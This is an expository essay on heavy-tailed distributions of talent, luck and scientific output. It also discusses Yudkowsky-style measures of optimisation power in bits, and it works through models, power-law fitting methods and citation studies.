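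In a typical run, the richest 20 people (2% of the population) ended with 44% of all the capital, and the richest fifth owned 80%. Pluchino and colleagues fitted a power law with a slope of −1.27 to the tail. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.27 would give the top 2% almost exactly the same share. The richest person had 2,560 units of capital and a talent of 0.61, barely above average, while the most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units.

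In Pluchino and colleagues' model, normally distributed talent leads to heavy-tailed success because random events double or halve a person's capital. They conclude that the hidden ingredient is "just randomness", but randomness alone wouldn't make the tail heavy. A person's final capital is 10 × 2^N, where N is the number of doublings minus the number of halvings. The winner's N was only 8, which gave 2,560 units. If each event had added or subtracted 10 units instead, the same luck would have left the winner with 90 units, and an exponential tail in N would have produced an exponential tail in capital.

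The multiplier also determines how heavy the tail is. With the same sequence of events and a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the winner would have had 21 units and the tail index would have been about 9. With a factor of 4, the index would have been about 0.6 and the mean infinite. The factor of 2 was a simplification, not an estimate from real careers, so the simulation shows that bounded talent can lead to a heavy tail, but not how heavy the tail of real success is.

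The power law also depends on how unevenly lucky events are spread across people. Pluchino and colleagues found that the number of lucky events per person followed an exponential distribution, with an average of 1.35 and a maximum of 10. If lucky events occurred independently at the same average rate for everyone, at least one person would reach 10 in fewer than two runs in a thousand. Lucky events probably cluster because the points move slowly and don't disappear, so a point that has reached someone once is likely to reach the same person again. Without this clustering, doubling would still give a heavy tail, but the tail would eventually fall faster than any power law.

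Challet (2019), in *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck Model*, removed the unlucky events from the model and found the same very large inequality. Bad luck is therefore not necessary for this inequality, which fits the view that repeated multiplication causes it.

The rules also limit the effect of talent, which can't prevent bad luck or bring a person more opportunities. Raising talent from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the average gain from a lucky event from 60% to 90%, but most people meet no more than two such events. People with a talent above 0.8 are also rare, making up about 2% of the population. They came first in 3 of 100 runs. The curve that Pluchino and colleagues fitted to 10,000 runs implies that they come first in about 7% of runs, so high talent does improve a person's chances of coming first. On average, the most talented person in a run ended with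 63 units, compared with 33 for people of average talent.

When Pluchino and colleagues doubled the standard deviation of talent to 0.2, the richest person in 100 runs had a talent of 0.97. Their finding that moderately talented people usually come out on top therefore depends partly on the assumption that talent varies little. Still, we can't infer a heavy tail in ability from a heavy tail in wealth or success, because a cumulative process can produce a heavy tail in wealth or success without one in ability.

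### Choosing the fastest of several approaches

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa proposed a toy model of how long a mind takes to solve problems. A task consists of n independent subtasks, which the mind completes one after another. For each subtask, the mind knows Q approaches, where Q represents its cognitive power. The time X that an approach takes is at least 1 and follows a power law, P(X > x) = x^(−α). The mind uses the fastest approach it knows.

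The fastest approach takes longer than x only if all Q approaches do. Since they are independent, we multiply their probabilities:

P(fastest time > x) = (x^(−α))^Q = x^(−αQ).

The tail index of the time per subtask is therefore αQ. The mean time is αQ/(αQ − 1) if Q is greater than 1/α, and infinite otherwise. If α is 0.2, the mean is finite only if Q is greater than 5.

| Approaches known (Q) | Tail index | Median time | Mean time | Chance of taking more than 1,000 |
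|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1 in 1 trillion |

On a typical subtask, a mind with five approaches is almost as fast as a mind with six. It falls behind on long tasks, because sooner or later it meets a subtask on which all its approaches are terrible. Below the threshold, the typical total time grows faster than the number of subtasks. With four approaches, for example, a task with ten times as many subtasks takes about 18 times as long. Above the threshold, the average time per subtask approaches a fixed value as tasks get longer, and adding approaches soon makes little difference. A mind with 20 approaches averages three-quarters of a subtask per unit of time, and no mind can average more than one.

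In this model, the times are heavy-tailed across subtasks. Q is a fixed number for each mind, and the times would still be heavy-tailed if every mind had a Q of 6 or if Q followed a bell curve. The model therefore gives no reason to think that cognitive power is heavy-tailed, although it shows how a small difference in cognitive power near the threshold could decide whether long tasks are feasible.

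Kwa justifies the power law by pointing out that most approaches to a problem are useless or far slower than the best. He can fill in some crossword clues in a second, while others might take him an hour or more. This is good evidence that times span several orders of magnitude, but it doesn't establish a power law. He expects the result to hold for many other heavy-tailed distributions, but the part about infinite means fails for the lognormal, whose mean is finite even for a mind that knows only one approach.

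The assumption that approaches are independent matters too. If a misunderstanding makes all of a mind's approaches slow, knowing more of them helps much less. In the extreme case where they all take the same time, the tail index stays at α however large Q is.

The assumption that the mind knows in advance which approach is fastest is also generous. A mind that didn't know could divide its time equally among all Q approaches, which would take Q times as long as using the fastest alone. The threshold would still be 5, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change the tail index, but the mean time would be 36 with six approaches, 20 with ten and 27 with twenty. Beyond ten, learning more approaches would make the mind slower unless it also got better at choosing between them.

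## How to test data for a heavy tail, with human performance as the case

A model can show how a heavy tail might arise, but we need data to find out whether a particular quantity has one. Human performance is a useful case because researchers have spent decades counting papers, sales and points scored, and still disagree about how the results are distributed.

### Fitting and comparing distributions

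Suppose we know how many papers each of several thousand scientists has published. We start by plotting the survival function, which is the fraction of cases at or above each value. We sort the scientists from the most papers to the fewest and plot the r-th of n scientists at a height of r/n, with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the counts follow a Pareto distribution with smallest value m and tail index α, then

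log P(X ≥ x) = α log m − α log x,

so the points lie close to a straight line with slope −α. Exponential and normal data bend downwards more and more steeply. Lognormal data also bend, but so gradually that much of the curve can look straight.

Many researchers have stopped at this point and read the tail index off the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn against this. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They also generated 10,000 values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and fitted a straight line to a histogram, the traditional method. This gave an index of about 0.4, with a margin of error too small to include the true value.

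Their own procedure has four steps:

1. Choose where the tail starts. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. For each possible threshold m, fit a power law to the cases above it and find the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Keep the threshold with the smallest such gap.
2. Estimate the tail index from the n cases above the threshold, using α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m). The standard error is about α̂/√n.
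3. Check that a power law is plausible. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each, and measure the same gap. If no more than 10% of the artificial gaps are larger than the real one, reject the power law.
4. Compare the power law with other distributions. The likelihood of a distribution is the probability density it assigns to the observed data. The logarithm of the ratio of two likelihoods is positive if the power law fits better and negative if its rival does. A further test shows whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

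The formula in the second step returns a tail index for any data, including data that don't follow a power law, so the last two steps are essential. The formula also assumes a continuous quantity. When Clauset and colleagues applied it to whole numbers starting at 1, it gave an index of 3.46 instead of 1.5. Measures of performance are often counts, which require a different formula, though replacing m with m − ½ in this one is accurate enough if the threshold is at least 6.

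They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that earlier writers had described as power laws, and rejected the power law for seven. Of the other 17, only the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* clearly fit a power law better than any of the alternatives.

### How the test goes wrong

The first danger is a small sample. Suppose five authors have sold 12,000, 15,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 150,000 books, and the tail starts at 10,000. The estimated tail index is 0.93, which implies an infinite mean. Without the fifth author it is 1.5, and the mean is finite. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 cases for estimating the index, but even with 50, an estimate of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.9. The top 1% would hold 66% of the total if the index were 1.1 and 11% if it were 1.9. Small samples also weaken the third step, which usually failed to reject a power law with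 100 values or fewer, even when the data were lognormal or exponential.

The choice of threshold also matters. Daniel and Todd describe how Michael Tauberg used two standard software packages to fit power laws to the time authors spend on the *New York Times* bestseller list. One package started the tail at five weeks and the other at six, which may be why the first gave a tail index of 1.08 and the second 1.20. This small difference in the index reduces the share of total time on the list held by the top 1% of authors from 71% to 46%.

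Even large samples often can't distinguish a power law from a lognormal distribution. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, explains that on logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a lognormal distribution is a parabola. A parabola has an extra parameter and can be almost straight, so it will fit at least as well. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal distribution for only one of their 24 data sets, the sizes of web downloads. Another data set covered citations to 415,229 scientific papers published in 1981, but the fitted tail started at 160 citations and so included only 3,455 papers. Neither distribution fit those papers significantly better in the likelihood test. Either one is adequate for describing them, but the two would give very different predictions of how many citations the top paper would have in a sample a thousand times larger.

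A ceiling on the measure can hide a heavy tail. Suppose output follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2, so the top 1% of workers produce 10% of the total. If the measure records every output above 10 as 10, their recorded share falls to 5.3%. That is slightly below the 5.6% share the top 1% would have under an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed.

Rare events cause the opposite error. When the average count is low, measures such as prizes, hit songs or papers in one leading journal exaggerate the differences between people. Imagine a profession in which everyone is equally good and wins an award at random about once in ten careers. About 90% of people win nothing, 9% win one award and 0.5% win two or more. The top 1% hold 15% of the awards through luck alone. If everyone could work for a hundred careers, luck would largely even out and the top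 1% would hold only about 1.9%.

Selection for success also changes the shape of the data, so rejecting a normal distribution is not enough to establish a heavy tail. Suppose performance is normal, with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and a researcher studies only people above 130. In this group the most common scores are just above 130 and higher scores are steadily rarer, so any test will reject a normal distribution. But the tail is still thin, since only one member of the group in a thousand exceeds 161.

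Daniel and Todd suspect that more selected groups have heavier tails, because success in them has had more opportunity to lead to further success. But several of their own figures show success less concentrated in the more selected group. The top fifth of directors of major American films took 80% of the box office, but among the 200 most successful directors, the top fifth took 40%. Among 5,500 musicians, the top fifth had 70% of all weeks in the *Billboard* Hot 100, but among those with at least 282 weeks, the top fifth had 35%. Selection removes the many people with very little success, so the leaders stand out less from those who remain.

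The same thing happens in the list of 401,445 mathematicians that Clauset and colleagues analysed, who averaged 7.2 papers each. The fitted tail contained only the 988 people with at least 133 papers. Its index was 3.3, which implies that the top 1% of this group wrote 4% of the group's papers. But the 988 made up only a quarter of 1% of all the mathematicians and had about 6.5% of everyone's papers, so output is more concentrated in the full population than within the tail.

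A power law fitted to the wealth of very rich Americans implied that the richest 1% of them held 68% of the group's wealth, which seemed to support the suspicion. Clauset and colleagues refitted the data and found a tail index of about 1.3, which lowers that share to about 35%. The richest 1% of all households hold almost the same share of total wealth. Clauset and colleagues also rejected the power law for these data, although none of the alternatives they tried fitted better.

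### Output in ordinary jobs

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) combined earlier studies of how much individual workers produce, and grouped the jobs by complexity. Output varied more, relative to the mean, in more complex jobs. Daniel and Todd report that the standard deviation of output among job applicants was 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs such as carrying mail, 32% in medium-complexity jobs such as cooking, and 48% in high-complexity jobs such as medicine.

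The shape of the distribution is less certain. Daniel and Todd assume a normal distribution for the two simpler groups and calculate that the top 1% of applicants would produce 3.0% of the output in low-complexity jobs and 3.7% in medium-complexity ones. Both figures appear to be about twice what they should be, since recalculating from the standard deviations gives 1.5% and 1.8%. For the top 1% to produce 3% of the output, they would have to average three times the mean, but under the same assumptions even the one-in-10,000 worker produces only 1.7 times the median.

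The correction affects their conclusion that a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution can be almost the same in practice. Their evidence was that the 3.7% is close to the 4.0% of papers that the most prolific 1% of scientists write. With the corrected figure, the top scientists' share is more than twice the top cooks' share.

Hunter and colleagues rejected the normal distribution for high-complexity jobs because it would give some workers negative output. With a standard deviation of 48% of the mean, about 2% of workers would fall below zero. Daniel and Todd consider this a weak argument, since a normal distribution cut off at zero would avoid negative output. The argument also doesn't establish a heavy tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, the one-in-10,000 worker produces 2.8 times the median under a normal distribution and 5.4 times under a lognormal one, so not knowing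 the distribution's shape matters most for the top performers we are interested in.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) studied researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and argued that performance often follows a Pareto distribution rather than a normal one. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied that large departures from normality are often an artefact of measurement. In their examples, call-centre workers' average time per call and professional basketball players' points per minute on court both had thin tails.

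A player's career points total is points per minute multiplied by minutes played. Dividing by minutes removes differences in opportunity, which seems right for comparing skill, but it also removes part of skill's effect on the total, because coaches give better players more time. The two sides disagree partly about which quantity should be called "performance", and no statistical test can settle that.

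Beck and colleagues compared the normal distribution only with the exponential, because their software often failed to fit a Pareto distribution. Daniel and Todd found this choice puzzling, because the exponential isn't heavy-tailed. The comparison can't show whether a heavy-tailed distribution would have fitted better than either.

Aguinis and colleagues (2016) later analysed 229 data sets on about 625,000 people to see whether features of a job, such as its complexity, predict heavier tails. They measured heaviness by the gap between the data and the best-fitting power law. Daniel and Todd doubt that this is a good measure, and their doubt seems justified. The gap shows how well a power law fits, not how heavy the tail is, so data with a tail index of 1.2 and data with an index of 5 can produce the same gap. The researchers also fitted the power law to all the data instead of looking for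 the start of a tail. Their results varied widely between similar fields. A power law was plausible for publications in ecology (p = 0.75) but not in environmental science (p = 0.00).

### Science, entertainment and start-ups

The table shows the top 1%'s share of output in several kinds of work. The figures come from Daniel and Todd, except the corrected ones for ordinary jobs.

| Output | Population | Share of the top 1% |
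|---|---|---|
| Work done in low-complexity jobs | Job applicants | 1.5% |
| Work done in medium-complexity jobs | Job applicants | 1.8% |
| Papers written | Physicists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Weeks in the *Billboard* Hot 100 | Musicians with at least 282 weeks | 5.0% |
| Box office revenue | The 200 most successful American film directors | 7.1% |
| Citations received | Physicists with long careers | 7.2% |
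| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least six weeks | 46% |
| Market value | Companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | Over 80% |

Every figure except Y Combinator's depends on a fitted distribution and is subject to the difficulties described above. The populations also differ so much that small gaps between rows mean little. The large gaps are more reliable, because no plausible fitting error could explain the difference between mail carriers and start-ups.

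The two figures for physicists are close to those of thin-tailed distributions such as the exponential, which gives 5.6%. Someone who cites start-up valuations to argue that scientific talent is heavy-tailed is using evidence from a much more extreme distribution than any of the science distributions in the table.

### Performance seen afterwards and performance predicted beforehand

An employer or investor has to choose people before they do the work. Daniel and Todd therefore distinguish *ex-post* performance, which we observe afterwards, from *ex-ante* performance, the best prediction we could have made beforehand.

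The two can have very different tails. Let Y be a person's eventual output, and suppose that Y = X × L, where X is something we can measure in advance and L is luck, independent of X. If we know X, our best prediction of Y is

E[Y | X] = X × E[L].

E[L] is the same for everyone, so the predictions have the same tail as X, however heavy the tail of L is. If X is a normally distributed test score and L is lognormal, output is heavy-tailed and the score predicts it, but the predictions are normally distributed. In a lottery, which is an extreme example, winnings are very unequal and people who buy more tickets win more on average, but the distribution of expected winnings has the same shape as the distribution of tickets bought.

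A good predictor of performance is therefore not enough to establish whether the tail is heavy. Psychologists agree that tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance, though estimates of the correlation range from 0.22 to 0.65, partly because researchers correct the data in different ways. Any of these correlations is compatible with either thin-tailed or heavy-tailed predictions.

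Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with a maximum score of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. Daniel and Todd infer that the number of citations predicted from the score is lognormal, because each extra point multiplies it by the same factor. But the score is capped, so even if the 4.5% holds over the whole range, a contestant with 42 points can expect only about six times as many citations as one with none. Although this difference is substantial, the predictions can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and they have little of one in the practical sense.

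They also mention a Canadian programme that rates inventions before they reach the market. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. The ratings were clearly useful for predicting success, but a chance of success is bounded. To learn whether predicted profits are heavy-tailed, we would also need to know how much the successful inventions earned and whether the ratings predicted those earnings.

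Daniel and Todd still guess that heavy-tailed predictions are common for complex work such as research or running an organisation. They reason that many factors multiply to produce performance, and that we can measure a good number of them in advance. They say this guess rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. They recommend that people who remain unsure move part of the way towards the heavy-tailed view. For instance, someone who thinks the top 1% of candidates are equally likely to account for 2% or 20% of expected output should plan for about 11%.

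### Separating luck from a personal factor in citations

The most detailed attempt to separate the two kinds of performance comes from physics. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied more than 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They counted each paper's citations in its first ten years. They kept 2,887 scientists who had careers of at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers and never went more than five years without one. The results therefore describe people who had managed to stay in the profession.

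They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any other. This suggests that scientists don't systematically get better or worse at producing important work. But some scientists' papers consistently receive more citations than others', so a model in which every paper's citations come from the same distribution doesn't fit the data.

Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed the Q-model. The number of citations c to a paper is

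c = Q × p,

where Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p is luck, which the model draws afresh for every paper from the same distribution. They assume that Q, p and the number of papers N are all lognormal.

To estimate a scientist's Q, we take logarithms, which gives log c = log Q + log p. We then average log c over many papers, which brings the luck term, log p, close to its known mean, and subtract that mean to get log Q. In the *Physical Review* data, the mean of ln p is 0.92, so a typical p is e^0.92, or about 2.5. If a scientist's papers have 5, 10 and 20 citations, their geometric mean is 10, and the estimate of Q is 10/2.5 = 4. The median Q is also about 2.5, which puts this scientist in roughly the top sixth, though a real estimate needs many more than three papers. The geometric mean keeps one famous paper from dominating the estimate, so a high Q requires consistently well-cited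 work.

Luck varies much more than Q. Daniel and Todd calculate from the fitted distributions that the luckiest paper in 10,000 has 36 times the median luck, while the top scientist in 10,000 has 5.5 times the median Q. These figures imply that luck accounts for about 82% of the variance in the logarithm of citations to a single paper. Luck partly cancels out over a career, so for a scientist with 28 papers, about the median, it accounts for roughly 14% of the variance in the average logarithm of citations.

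Daniel and Todd conclude that scientists' total citations differ mainly because of Q. This doesn't quite follow from the model. Expected total citations are N × Q × E[p], so they are proportional to the number of papers, N, as well as to Q, and N varies slightly more between scientists.

They also present the Q-model as direct evidence that predictable scientific performance is heavy-tailed, which is strictly true because every lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed. But Q varies so little that the top 1% of scientists have only 3.1% of total Q, less than they would under an exponential distribution. Employers also can't observe Q directly. If we estimate it from a scientist's first 20 papers and allow for the remaining luck, the top 1% of predictions make up about 2.8% of the total, or about 2.3% with only five papers. The evidence therefore favours a predictable difference between the best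 and the typical scientist in this group of several times, not several orders of magnitude.

The lognormal shape is uncertain. Sinatra and colleagues showed that their model performs better than one without differences between scientists, but they didn't compare the lognormal distribution with other heavy-tailed ones. The model could be badly wrong about a scientist rarer than any in the sample.

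### Does Q measure ability?

Sinatra and colleagues interpret Q as individual ability. One point in favour of this is that Q predicts outcomes that aren't used to calculate it. Q estimated from the first 6, 10 or 15 years of publications identified future Nobel laureates better than total citations or the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. The number of papers was barely better than chance. The abstract of *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* also stresses that Q is stable during a career, as we would expect of a personal trait. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the same model outside science and found that the model fitted the careers in that study's data well.

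Among scientists with more than 70 papers, h-index predictions based on a Q estimated from their first 20 papers were off by more than two standard deviations in about 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues (2018) found that scientists have "hot streaks", short periods in which their work has more impact than usual, so Q isn't strictly constant. An estimate based on the first six years of a career isn't available until 16 years in, because the last of those papers need ten years to collect their citations.

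A deeper objection is that Q captures anything that raises the citations of all of a person's papers. This could be ability, but it could also be a fashionable research topic, a famous university, well-connected co-authors or a good reputation, all of which can last for decades.

Simkin built a model to show that reputation could be enough. He based it on evidence that scientists copy many of their references from other papers without reading the originals. He and a colleague had earlier estimated, from how often identical misprints recur in reference lists, that about 80% of citations are copies. In the simulation, 1,000 equally talented scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first round of citations is random. Each later round represents six months, and 90% of its new citations are copied from the round before, while the other 10% are self-citations. The chance of copying a citation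 rises with the logarithm of the cited author's total citations.

A scientist who is lucky in the first round therefore gains an advantage for all 25 papers. If citations were spread at random, the chance that any scientist would have three of the 25 most-cited papers would be 0.2%. In more than half of Simkin's simulations, at least one scientist did. The simulated distributions of Q and p also resembled those in the real data. An analyst who applied the Q-model to the simulated data would find scientists with high Q, although the simulation doesn't include talent.

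In Simkin's model, however, all the papers appear at the start, so it can't show whether reputation would produce a Q that stays the same from early papers to late ones. If reputation were the main cause, we might expect scientists' papers to receive more citations as they became better known. Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend. A model in which people publish throughout their careers could test whether the logarithm makes reputation grow slowly enough to fit that finding.

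Prizes provide a partial check, since a committee is supposed to judge the work itself. Simkin searched a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists for winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He found only 6 of 22, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not among them. Simkin concluded that if Q is a talent, it is not a mathematical one. But the list contains fewer than 1% of mathematicians, so Abel laureates appear in it about 29 times as often as mathematicians in general. Citations are evidently strongly related to the quality of the work, but someone can do the best work in a field without being cited exceptionally often.

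### From output back to ability

Inferring the tail of ability from the tail of output can be misleading, as the careers of these physicists show. The top 1% receive 7.2% of the citations, but the top 1% by Q have only 3.1% of the total Q, and Q itself may include reputation and other advantages. The remaining concentration in citations comes from luck and differences in the number of papers. For authors and start-ups, the table gives only the final output, so we can't say how much of the 46% or the 80% reflects lasting differences between people.

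Repeated success is better evidence of a lasting advantage than a single extreme result. Someone who founds one company worth billions may have been lucky, but someone who founds four, with different partners and in different markets, probably has a lasting advantage. To attribute that advantage to ability, we would also have to rule out the money and contacts from the first success as its cause.

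Even a lasting advantage that is entirely internal needn't be heavy-tailed in every unit. Shockley speculated that scientists may differ modestly in how many ideas they can keep in mind at once. Someone who can combine any of n ideas has 2^n possible combinations, which is 128 for 7 ideas and 1,024 for 10. If n is normally distributed, the number of combinations is lognormal, so this ability is heavy-tailed if we count combinations but not if we count ideas. Evidence from ordinary jobs doesn't favour explanations in which traits amplify one another. A study of four data sets by Sackett and colleagues (1998) and a meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2017) both found that adding traits such as ability and personality predicts job performance better than multiplying them. Daniel and Todd point out that this research mostly concerns typical jobs, so it may not apply to science or senior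 management.

Thin-tailed output also doesn't show that ability is thin-tailed, because some jobs limit how much a person can produce. A cook can't prepare more meals than customers order, and a mail carrier can't deliver more letters than arrive. The same people could still differ greatly at a task without those limits.

One way to avoid the problem is to define ability as the output we would expect from a person with the same resources and opportunities as everyone else. Ability then has a natural unit, and if expected output is heavy-tailed, so is ability, by definition. To measure it, researchers would have to give many people the same task, with no ceiling on the score, and repeat it often enough for luck to average out. Citations, sales and company valuations don't measure ability in this sense, because they come from careers with unequal opportunities.

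## Optimisation power measured against chance

Researchers can't give every agent the same task, and many achievements have no natural unit. One way around both problems is to ask how likely a result at least as good would have been by chance. This requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes and a probability for each.

### From a ranking to bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known measure of this kind in two essays from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It uses the default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if no optimiser acts. Let p be the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power is then

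−log₂ p bits.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and we achieve the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so p is 1/4 and we score 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the maximum, and the worst scores 0. In general, the maximum is −log₂ of the default probability of the best outcome. There is no maximum if better and rarer outcomes always exist.

The logarithm makes scores add across the stages of a search. If a random draw has probability p of being at least as good as a given outcome, finding one that good takes 1/p draws on average. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) looked for a measure of search effort that depends continuously on the target's probability, increases as the target gets rarer, and adds up over stages. If one stage narrows the options to a fraction p and the next keeps a fraction q of those,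 the measure must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only positive multiples of −log p meet all three conditions. For example, narrowing a million candidates to a thousand takes about 10 bits, and so does narrowing a thousand to one.

Rescoring outcomes without changing their order can change the tail of the scores, but not the number of bits. An investor who cares about dollars and one who cares about the logarithm of dollars rank guaranteed sums in the same order, so a given sum represents the same number of bits for both. The measure's unit comes from the default distribution rather than the outcomes, so its results depend heavily on that distribution.

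### One achievement, three tails

We can report the same achievement as p, as bits or as 1/p. Suppose that outcomes come from a continuous default distribution and no optimiser is at work. The best tenth of outcomes are those with a p of at most 0.1, and the same holds for any other fraction, so p is uniform between 0 and 1. The rule for changing units then gives

P(−log₂ p > b) = P(p < 2^(−b)) = 2^(−b)

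P(1/p > y) = P(p < 1/y) = 1/y.

| Form | Median outcome | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 1,000,000 | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | Uniform, bounded |
| Bits | 1 | 10 | 19.9 | Exponential, mean 1.44 |
| 1/p | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Pareto, tail index 1, infinite mean |

These three distributions, including the heavy tail of 1/p, follow from the definition, whether the outcomes are heights or fortunes. They describe the outcomes of a random process with no optimiser, so we can't infer from them how much agents differ from one another. If every agent scored exactly 20 bits, all agents would be equal in each of the three forms. If agents' scores in bits followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, then 1/p would be lognormal across agents, and one agent in a thousand would have a 1/p over 600 times the median. We need data on agents to choose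 between these possibilities.

All three forms are bounded if the number of outcomes is finite. With N equally likely outcomes, the k-th best has a 1/p of N/k, so the average of 1/p is

H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This is the N-th harmonic number, approximately ln N + 0.58. It is 7.5 for a thousand outcomes and 14.4 for a million. It is finite for any finite N but grows without limit as N increases, which is the finite-set counterpart of the infinite mean.

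### How many bits luck can produce

The harmonic number also gives the average score of the best of N random tries. Bits have the same exponential distribution as the lifetimes of light bulbs that never age, so we can picture the tries as N such bulbs switched on together. If the average lifetime is one year, the first failure comes after 1/N years on average, the next after a further 1/(N − 1) years, and so on, until the last surviving bulb lasts one more year. The longest lifetime therefore averages H_N years. For bits, the average of a single try is 1/ln 2, so the best of N tries averages

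H_N / ln 2 bits.

The best of N random tries has an average optimisation power of 1.4 bits for one try, 4.2 for ten, 10.8 for a thousand and 20.8 for a million. Doubling the number of tries adds about one bit. The standard deviation is about 1.85 bits for any large N, so luck can easily move the result by a few bits.

A score of 10.8 bits could therefore come from one choice by a capable agent, from the best of a thousand blind guesses, or from the luckiest of a thousand agents who each guessed once. To interpret a record, we need to know how many tries there were.

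Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised we should be by the outcome if there were no optimiser, which makes a high score evidence of one. A commenter on his essay compared this to a common mistake with p-values, which describe how easily chance could produce a result. We also need to know how probable the outcome would be if there were an optimiser. For example, if any optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a score this high only once in 1,024 tries.

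Anyone can also produce a high score by choosing the preferences after seeing the outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if we assume that someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume an optimiser only if describing its preferences and its power shortens our total description of events. Specifying the desired sequence takes 30 bits, so assuming an optimiser does not shorten the description.

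### Rarity and value

The number of bits measures how rare an outcome is, not how much better it is than the alternatives. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, begins with this objection, arguing that an AI is no cause for fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter imagined a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. Another commenter considered this a strength of the measure, because it shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement.

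To convert bits into value, we need the distribution of value under the default. The outcome at b bits is the value that a random outcome exceeds with probability 2^(−b). The table gives this value for four default distributions, each with a median of 100.

| Default distribution of value | 10 bits | 20 bits | 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 200 | 199.8 | 199.9998 | Almost exactly 200 |
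| Normal, standard deviation 15 | 146 | 171 | 206 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 2,260 | 72,400 | 74 million |

Each extra bit adds 100 to the value under the exponential distribution, while every two extra bits double it under the Pareto distribution. Going from 10 to 20 bits increases the value by 17% under the normal default and multiplies it by 32 under the Pareto default. These figures assume that the optimiser ranks outcomes by their true value rather than by a flawed proxy. Two people could agree on how many bits a future AI will have and still disagree about how much it will accomplish, because they expect different distributions of value.

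### Difficulty and computing resources

Rarity also differs from difficulty. A commenter in the same discussion compared finding the number y that makes x + y equal to z with finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a logical formula. The first problem takes only subtraction, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for the second. If we choose the sizes of the problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator that solves the first scores as many bits as a program that solves the second.

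Another participant objected that the measure ignores computing resources. Exhaustive search, which checks every possibility, always finds the best outcome given enough time, so a very crude method gets the highest possible score. The reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, in a particular situation. If an AI's owners will destroy it in a year unless it produces something, it gets no credit for a search that would take a billion years. The objector answered that the score for exhaustive search then depends on whether it runs for ten minutes or ten years, so someone has to state the limits.

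The reply works for predicting what a particular system will achieve, but not for judging which method is better. For that, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and called intelligence "efficient optimization". Evolution is stupid by this standard because it used far more time and material than human engineers do, even though it produced butterflies, which nobody can yet build.

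However, dividing bits by resources makes random search look less efficient the longer it runs, even though the method stays the same. One random try averages 1.44 bits, while a thousand tries average 10.8 bits in total, or about 0.011 per try, which is roughly 130 times less. Comparing the resources each method needs to reach the same outcome avoids this problem.

The total also depends on what counts as a separate task. Yudkowsky notes that the chess computer Deep Blue was a single achievement for its programmers, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Bits from independent games add up, so a program that plays a hundred games scores a hundred times as many bits as one that plays a single game equally well.

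### Choosing the default distribution

A more fundamental objection is that the result depends on a default distribution that nobody knows how to choose. *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10^29 atoms would form a car, so its designers score an enormous number of bits if we count all arrangements, but far fewer if we count only working vehicles.

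A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. We can fix this by choosing a default in which the person presses a button at random, since the best world then has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit. But this default already includes the fact that made the task easy, which is that pressing a button is enough to bring about the best world. The commenter concluded that finding the right default is "the entire problem", because it amounts to working out which tasks are easy and which are hard.

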